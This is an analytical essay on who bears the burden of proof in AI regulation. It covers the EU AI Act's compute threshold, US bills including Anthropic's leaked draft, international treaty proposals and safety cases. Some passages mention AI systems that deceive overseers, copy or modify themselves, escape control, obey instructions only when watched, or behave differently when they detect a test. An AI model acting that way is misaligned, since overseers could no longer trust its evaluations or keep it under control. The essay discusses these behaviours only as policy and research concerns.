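The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across society. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

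A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion fragments it needs about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the presumption applies without anyone having to show that the model can do anything dangerous.

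Article 52 sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will.
2. It may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission decides. If the arguments fall short, it rejects them and the model stays in the group.

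The article does not suspend the extra duties while the Commission considers the arguments, so a slow decision hurts the developer. For models below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission. It can still place a smaller model in the group, but it has to justify the decision using criteria such as test results, autonomy and the number of business users. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so, apart from a model's size and its number of business users.

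If Article 52 is read strictly, the developer's burden is nearly impossible to meet. Anthropic could not rule out one specific danger for Claude Opus 4, and Article 52 covers systemic risk in general. The most likely candidate for an exception is a model that turned out much weaker than expected for its training compute.

The burden is tolerable because a developer that loses the argument can still sell the model, though it must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Suppose these duties cost €10 million and would prevent 1% of a €50 billion loss if the model is dangerous. F is then €10 million and M is €500 million, so the duties are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 2%. If losing the argument meant a ban, F would include all the benefits of the model, and the same presumption would be much harder to defend.

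Computing power is a crude proxy for danger. Anthropic (2026) uses the same figure in its proposals for regulation, but notes that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time, so a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The Commission can adjust the figure without new legislation, but a capability threshold would bring back the dispute over what tests prove, which the presumption avoids.

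Under the Act as adopted, the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them begins in August 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary code on how to comply in 2025, but Meta refused. It is unclear whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption.

The law is weaker on how much safety is enough. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) criticizes AI safety laws for largely building on frameworks that developers write for themselves, leaving "the party whose conduct is in question to decide which risks are tolerable". This criticism applies more to California's law than to the EU's, since the Commission can reject a developer's assessment. As with REACH, that power works only if the Commission has enough experts to check the assessments.

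### A ban on "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence.

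The bill lists six such traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include its capacity to hack past restrictions, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits, even inside a company.

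In a prosecution under the bill, the government would bear the burden of proof, as in any American criminal case. It would have to prove that a system had a listed trait, but not that the system had hurt anyone or was likely to. The bill therefore makes the burden much easier to meet, as the 1961 drug treaty does by requiring only that a new drug resemble a listed one.

Penalties would also cover reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial risk, so a developer that could not rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic could not with Opus 4, would risk penalties by building the model. In practice, doubt would count against the developer even though the government would carry the burden of proof in court.

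For advanced AI without the listed traits, the bill explicitly reverses the burden of proof. Development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The published descriptions of the bill mention no similar permit for a model with any of the listed traits, however strong its safeguards.

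This is a serious problem because the leading models already have some of the traits. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use, which is right if the sponsors' description is accurate. The bill would probably outlaw both Fable 5, which Anthropic released with safeguards against hacking, and the version that defenders used to find flaws.

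The sponsors could answer that M includes human extinction, so even a small probability justifies a large F. If M is 1,000 times F, the threshold is about 0.1%. This is a reasonable argument for strict control of systems close to superintelligence. It is weaker for a model that is only good at deceiving people or finding software flaws, because the probability that such a model leads to extinction may be far below 0.1%. The words "could lead to" also do not require anyone to estimate that probability.

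Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and in November he called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. A narrower ban would affect fewer useful models, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the existing bill never does. The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. A prosecution could depend on whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

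### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has a $500 million revenue test and covers models above the EU law's training-compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days.

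Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a hacking model would meet the damage threshold by raising that cost by only 0.2%. Imminence is harder to show. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times the draft's figure, but a judge would be unlikely to call the attack imminent. The draft suits a model that is already running out of control better than one that makes a rare disaster more likely, which is closer to what worried the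 companies that tested for biological weapons.

The main bill then before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan had written that Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade her to support the longer draft it came from, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require outside evaluators to assess developers, and both override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies the main differences:

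- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for them. Under Anthropic's draft they certify themselves, and the developer can pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
- **Blocking a model.** Anthropic's draft makes this much harder. Commerce has to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator has found, and the court decides "without deference" to either.
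- **State powers.** Anthropic's draft also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is a strong objection because the government would depend on those evaluators for most of what it knew about a model. A developer that chose a lenient evaluator would make it harder for Commerce to meet its burden later.

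Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that a judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to the developer, its users and the public (F in the threshold formula), but not the harm of leaving it on sale (M). The omission has a limited effect because Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic risk to win, so the judge would hear about M anyway. But a judge who follows the text could still find a grave risk and refuse the order because too many businesses rely on the model.

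The draft was also stricter on the government than Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Changing "significant" to "imminent" replaces a test of how large the risk is with a test of how soon the harm will come, which would exclude many risks that the June wording covered.

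### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and might need another look.

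He conceded less on the burden of proof. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so it "should be guarded against abuse" and courts should apply a meaningful standard, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to urgent action on workplace safety or chemical risks.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent.

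Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, and a judge might have ended the June suspension of Fable 5 sooner. But the episode supports a fast hearing more than a high standard of proof. Federal courts can already issue temporary orders that expire after 14 days unless a judge extends them. A similar order could rest on plausible evidence and be followed by a full hearing at which the developer had to show that its safeguards worked. This process would have limited the damage from June's mistake and still let the government act quickly on a real danger.

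On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes in the process and said that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The three American proposals may not matter much in the short run. In September, sources told Semafor that a Senate bill still in preparation was the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

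### How much evidence should a rule need?

Before the argument over Anthropic's draft, there was already a debate about whether governments should regulate AI without firm evidence of harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

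Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to this kind of reasoning in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is essential, but argue that a high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than harms that have never happened, and companies choose what to disclose about their own models. Casper and his colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 ways to do this.

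In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) are more sympathetic to evidence-based policy than Casper and his colleagues, but they make similar recommendations. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent researchers who look for flaws. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, with Bommasani and colleagues worrying more about policy that follows hype than about what happens while the evidence is missing, which is the main concern for Casper and his colleagues.

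Duties to test or disclose don't determine what happens when the results are ambiguous, and evidence is useful only if somebody can act on it. For a model with a 10% probability of being harmful, where F is 5 and M is 50, the expected loss is 4.5 if the regulator controls it and 5 if the regulator leaves it alone. A test that settled whether the model was harmful would remove the loss, so it would be worth up to 4.5. If the regulator has no power to control the model, the expected loss stays at 5 whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to the regulator. The result might still help customers or lead the developer to act voluntarily.

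California chose to gather evidence. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, but it has no general rule against releasing a dangerous model. Other states have also passed milder laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills have failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

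The veto therefore delayed legislation by a year and led to a weaker law. It is a poor example of endless delay, though, because Newsom said what was missing, commissioned it and acted when it arrived, which the governments that block the listing of chrysotile have never done.

### The charge of manufacturing doubt

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Spending money to elect sympathetic politicians is different from exaggerating uncertainty to delay control, as the tobacco industry did and as campaigners sometimes accuse AI companies of doing.

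Most of the documented lobbying concerns what the rules should say and who should write them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing partly that the federal government should regulate such risks. In 2026 it objected to AI provisions in a Massachusetts bill and recommended a requirement like one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Companies may have selfish reasons for these positions, but they can hold them without denying that a hazard exists.

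Two cases are closer parallels. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told British legislators that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, meaning that nobody can follow an AI model's reasoning. This was false, and it made the case for regulation look weaker than it was. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize the company, under threat of losing their shares. These agreements could have kept evidence from the public, but they do not prove that OpenAI was hiding a known danger.

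The comparison with tobacco and asbestos fails mainly because the evidence is different. Researchers had counted the deaths from smoking and asbestos long before the producers stopped disputing them. Nobody can count deaths from an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so someone who doubts that one is likely may be sincere. Many of those asking for more evidence are also academics with no product to defend, though some depend on companies for funding or computing power.

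AI developers have also publicized the dangers of their own products, which chrysotile producers never did. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a public release, and it endorsed SB 53. In September, according to Gold, a researcher who had resigned from the company warned that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity within the decade. Several AI executives have said much the same in public, whereas tobacco executives kept their beliefs about the dangers of their products private. The AI executives' warnings can attract investors and customers, so they do not prove good faith, but they make it harder to accuse the companies of denying the risk.

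Endorsing SB 53 also required fairly little change from Anthropic, which said the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports rules that could stop it from selling something, and the October draft did badly on it.

Critics could more accurately say that Anthropic has applied different standards of proof to itself and to the government. It took precautions based on doubt about Opus 4 and a forecast about AI-accelerated progress, but its draft bill would have required the government to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Some difference is justified, since a company can easily reverse its own precautions and a government can abuse its power to impose them. But the developer holds most of the evidence. A fairer bill would let Commerce rely on a developer's tests and forecasts,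 and require the developer to explain why they do not justify a temporary halt.

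## Treaty proposals that would make AI developers demonstrate safety

Anthropic's draft bill would leave a model on sale until the government convinced a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Scientists and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would instead require the developer of a very capable model to first satisfy an authority that the model is safe enough. Governments have adopted none of these proposals. They differ over what a developer has to show and to whom, and some leave much of the burden of proof with the authorities.

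### Red lines that developers must show they will not cross

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI scientists from China and the West. In 2023, participants said developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction" both during training and before release, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

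IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, sets out what developers would have to demonstrate. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Nor should it consistently mislead its designers or regulators about such abilities, unduly increase its own power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The statement puts the "onus" on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These standards are very different, since developers already run tests but nobody can mathematically prove that a leading model will never help with a weapon.

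IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice six months later, is more specific. Models below "early-warning thresholds" would need only limited testing. Before releasing a more capable model, the developer would have to give its national authority a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The case should be a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community", and independent auditors would check it with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could also require experts to approve the case before any further training. The statement does not specify who must show that a model has reached an early-warning threshold. If the authority must, a developer could avoid the procedure by testing its model badly.

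Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing organization Concordia AI, defended red lines at a 2024 summit in Seoul. AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit* records his argument that the uncertainty about AI, the stakes and the possible speed of progress called for the precautionary principle. This is a good reason to draw the lines early, but it does not by itself determine who has to prove whether a model will cross one.

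*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes eventually applying a similar rule before training starts. Developers would submit a risk assessment for each very large training run, and the run should not go ahead unless regulators could be assured that the risk was low enough. An international agency would monitor the national regulators.

### A pause that depends on a finding of risk

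*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would periodically evaluate these models during development, with access to their inner workings.

Two rules in the proposal place the burden of proof differently. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But member states have to pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but has not determined that it is dangerous, development would probably continue, because only the second rule specifies a consequence. The institutes may require a safety case but don't have to.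 The proposal does not explain how a pause would end.

### Prohibitions and how they would end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times that many, by Belfield's figures. The draft presumes that unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a particular run was dangerous.

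The burden is lighter for training runs below the ban's threshold. Anyone planning a run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations must report it to a new international agency. The run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. Smaller runs need no approval.

The treaty would last indefinitely, and the draft sets no condition for ending the ban. The agency's fifteen-member council could allow exceptions, such as medical technology, if ten members voted for them and the agency's director-general considered them safe. Oddly, raising the computing limit for everyone would take only a simple majority. The draft also lets states sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. A false alarm could start a war, so using force should require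 much stronger evidence than refusing a permit.

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

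Unlike the MIRI draft, the statement specifies conditions for ending the ban, but it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or what share of them would be enough. If "broad consensus" means near-unanimity, a few dissenters could keep the ban in place, just as a few governments keep chrysotile off the Rotterdam list. Even perfect evidence of safety would not be enough to lift the ban without public support, because the signatories want people to have a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

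### Licences and the United Nations in 2026

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety and red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes in the official summary were broader, such as unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children.

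In New York that September, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to set controls on their technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI. Campaigners wanted more, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot".

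In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, by calling for licences that would require companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe, both before development and before release. If "guarantee" means certainty, no company could get a licence. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

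| Proposal | Default outcome | Who must show what to whom | Standard of proof | How a prohibition ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Venice | No release above the early-warning thresholds | Developer shows its national authority that the model will not cross red lines | High confidence, enough to convince scientists | The authority accepts the safety case |
| Belfield | No very large training run | Developer shows the regulator that the run is acceptably safe | Risk "sufficiently low" | The regulator approves the run |
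| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development continues under evaluation | Safety institutes must find a risk before a pause | "Unacceptable" risk, not defined | Not stated |
| MIRI draft | No training above the limit | Whoever wants an exception must satisfy the agency | The director-general considers it safe | Exceptions or a higher limit, by vote |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence | Its supporters must persuade scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong public support | Both conditions are met |
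| Aguirre's licences | No development or release | Company shows its government that the system is controllable and safe | A guarantee | The government grants a licence |

That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A White House official had told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralized control by international bodies, according to AI Safety in China. China wants the UN to play a central role. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty will be effective only if both countries take part, so its prospects are poor for now.

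### What affirmative safety requires

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) points out that AI developers mostly test for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should have to present evidence that they keep particular risks below levels set by a regulator, even when there is no clear evidence of danger.

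The regulator would start by naming the risks and setting a maximum probability for each. Wasil and colleagues give the examples of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The developer would then present evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

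One of their examples shows why evidence about internal workings matters. Testers prepare a hundred models that behave identically on a chosen set of questions, but some have learned to follow instructions only when somebody seems to be monitoring them. The developer must identify these using its tools for examining a model's internal activity. If it cannot, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how its own model will behave after release. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that such tools had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

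The threshold formula can be used to work out how costly a catastrophe must be to justify a given ceiling. If keeping a harmless model off the market loses $10 billion, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost about $1,000 trillion, which is equivalent to 100 million deaths at $10 million each. That death toll is plausible for an engineered pandemic. But Wasil and colleagues suggest the same ceiling for hacking abilities, and the illustrative $50 billion loss from releasing Mythos Preview would justify a ceiling no stricter than about 17%.

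The table also gives no time period for the ceilings. If developers release 50 models a year and each carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk is 1 in 2,000 a year. A regulator that wants to limit the total would need to set that limit first and then divide it among the models.

### A safety case for one ability

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since used them. A case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. An argument breaks the claim into parts and explains why the parts together support it, and each part needs evidence. Reviewers then look for overlooked hazards, weak evidence and steps in the argument that don't follow.

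Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows a lot about biology. The developer claims that a year of public access, with safeguards, would add less than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a biological attack that kills many people. It argues that the model would lead to an additional attack only if someone tried, got past the safeguards, and succeeded with the model's help where they would otherwise have failed. The figures are invented.

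| Part of the argument | Evidence | Estimate | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try in a year | Police records, suspicious requests to earlier models | 100 | A better model may attract more people |
| Share who get past the safeguards | Attempts by hired testers | 1 in 100 | Someone may publish a method that anyone can use |
| Share of those who succeed only because of the model | Laboratory trials with novices, using harmless substitutes | 1 in 1,000 | People who defeat the safeguards may be more skilled than the volunteers |

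Multiplying the estimates gives 100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times the ceiling. The developer could try to reduce the share who get past the safeguards to 1 in 10,000, or retrain the model without the most dangerous material. If it published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, and the risk would rise to 1 in 10 a year.

Challenges to the estimate's assumptions matter more than the calculation itself. If people who defeat the safeguards are ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory as the novice volunteers were, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The volunteers may also have had less help than the model could give, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A good safety case would address these possibilities and commit the developer to a response, such as suspending access if somebody publishes a way around the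 safeguards.

### The 2026 critique of AI safety cases

Specialists in safety engineering think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object mainly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its final tests.

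This criticism is fair, because the sketch above takes the trained model as given. A developer that began its safety case earlier would have had to consider removing dangerous biology from the training data while that was still easy, as well as the theft of the model before release.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize how people construct the arguments. One published template for hacking abilities links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument to connect them. This matters because a model can fail every test and still be dangerous if the tests were too easy. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official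 inquiry found that its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Their own proposals are less convincing on how much risk is acceptable. They recommend the British rule that a company must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They suggest this helps with hazards such as human extinction, whose severity seems infinite. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the regulator still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a ceiling. In their worked example for weapons, they add one training method after another to reduce harmful answers but never estimate the risk that remains.

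### Is a duty to demonstrate safety a ban?

Affirmative safety would require developers to give evidence that the risk is below a set level. The most common objection is that nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so requiring proof amounts to a ban. This is true of a rule that requires certainty, but affirmative safety allows some risk. American nuclear regulators do the same, and companies can still build reactors. The regulators expect a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. A country with a hundred reactors at that limit should expect one damaged core per century.

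Testing can provide this kind of evidence. If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds with probability r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. So if 30,000 attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. No number of failed attempts can prove that the rate is zero. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble those real attackers would make, which is much harder to establish than the number of attempts.

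A more serious form of the objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a leading AI model. Engineers can use long records to estimate how often a pump or valve fails, but no such records exist for AI-assisted pandemics. The British AI Security Institute has acknowledged that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Under a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000, an honest regulator would probably have to refuse the most capable models today, much as New Zealand's regulator would have had to refuse every party drug.

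The rule would still not ban all models. Scholefield and colleagues summarize Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, though passing does not necessarily make a model dangerous. Weak models could therefore meet the burden of proof fairly easily. For stronger ones, a regulator could set a standard that developers can meet, such as a fixed amount of independent testing, and admit that it does not know the exact risk. Or it could keep the strict ceiling and accept that this bans them until the science improves. MIRI would welcome that outcome, but governments should choose it openly.

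### The developer controls the evidence

A company that has to prove its model safe also decides which tests to run and which results to submit. This could make the evidence misleading even if every result is true. Suppose a round of testing has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that runs ten rounds has a 97% chance of getting at least one that misses it, and could submit only that one.

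The remedy is to make developers supply the evidence without letting them control it. A treaty could require them to register tests in advance and report all of them, and could give public evaluators full access to the model to run their own. Scholefield and colleagues recommend such evaluators for the most serious risks, partly because a developer may not want to find flaws in its own product. Refusing access should count against the developer. Even with full access, the evaluators would know less about the model than its developer does. Chemical companies likewise know their products better than ECHA does, and poor dossiers got past ECHA for years.

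Leaving the burden of proof on the authorities would make the problem worse, because they would need the same evidence from a company that would benefit from withholding it.

### States that certify their own companies

Under the Venice statement, developers have to satisfy their own national authorities, and states should work towards recognizing one another's safety frameworks. A government with a valuable AI industry might approve a weak safety case, as a lenient authority can under the London Protocol on dumping. It might also reject good safety cases from its developers' foreign rivals.

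Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that terms such as "safety case" have already "doubled as tools of industrial policy", protecting American firms and excluding others. Dong also says access to Mythos followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. The best-known partners in April were American, but Anthropic had a security reason to keep the group small, and Dong offers little evidence about its motives. The complaint still matters because a Chinese government that shared it would not accept an American certificate.

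Dong proposes verification that does not require trust, as in Cold War arms control. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, and cryptographic methods would let a developer prove which model it had tested without revealing the weights. These methods can expose a false record of a test but cannot show that the test was good.

The IDAIS statement from Beijing would also have international auditors check national rules and make access to global markets depend on the result. Belfield would allow only countries with certified regulation to import advanced chips. Both are good ways to discourage lenient certification if the auditors can examine individual cases as well as the rules, since a government can have excellent rules and still approve everything.

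### Rules that favour the less careful

A duty to prepare safety cases, like the restrictions on Mythos Preview, could lead customers to choose less careful developers, especially if an important country stayed outside the treaty.

Belfield answers that advanced chips give governments unusual control over who can train large models. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas at least six companies make each of the comparable nuclear goods he considers. A state that refused to regulate its developers could lose its supply of chips. But this threat works only while dangerous models need vast amounts of computing, and Belfield acknowledges that more efficient training methods would weaken his case. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research into such methods, but the restriction would be hard to enforce and would also stop a great deal of harmless science.

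The objection also applies to any strict rule, including one that bans a model only after the authorities prove it hazardous. The United States, which has many of the leading developers, currently opposes international control and so would be outside the treaty.

### The case for making proponents prove the hazard

Some people would keep the burden of proof on those who want controls. They can accept that AI could be dangerous and argue that governments should agree on what evidence would justify stopping a model, look for it promptly and act when they find it. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and suggests working backwards from tests that would persuade them, such as a randomized trial of whether a model lets non-experts make a biological weapon.

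A finding of hazard identifies a specific ability and a route to harm, so a court can review it and the developer knows what to fix. A regulator who only has to be "not convinced" can refuse almost anything, for good or bad reasons, and a government could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. It is also hard to identify the people who would have benefited from a model that was never released, so a cautious regulator faces little pressure to correct a false alarm.

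One objection to reversing the burden of proof is that large companies can afford safety cases more easily than new competitors or universities can. Belfield replies that only a few giant firms train the largest models and that the cost would be a small part of their budgets. This answers the objection for now, but it won't if training becomes cheap or regulators lower the compute threshold. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

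Governments may also be more willing to join a treaty that stops development only after a clear finding, and a treaty that major countries join could do more good than a stricter one they ignore. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to concrete harm, which is why they want companies to report incidents.

These are good arguments where harm builds up slowly and governments can reverse it. Their main weakness is that danger can be as hard to prove as safety. Suppose 1% of novices could complete a harmless substitute for a weapon-making task without an AI model, and 3% could with one. Tripling the success rate would be alarming, but a trial would need more than 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The groups in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had eight to ten. Recruiting and training 1,500 volunteers for laboratory work could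 easily take a year, and by then a comparable open-weight model might be available to everyone.
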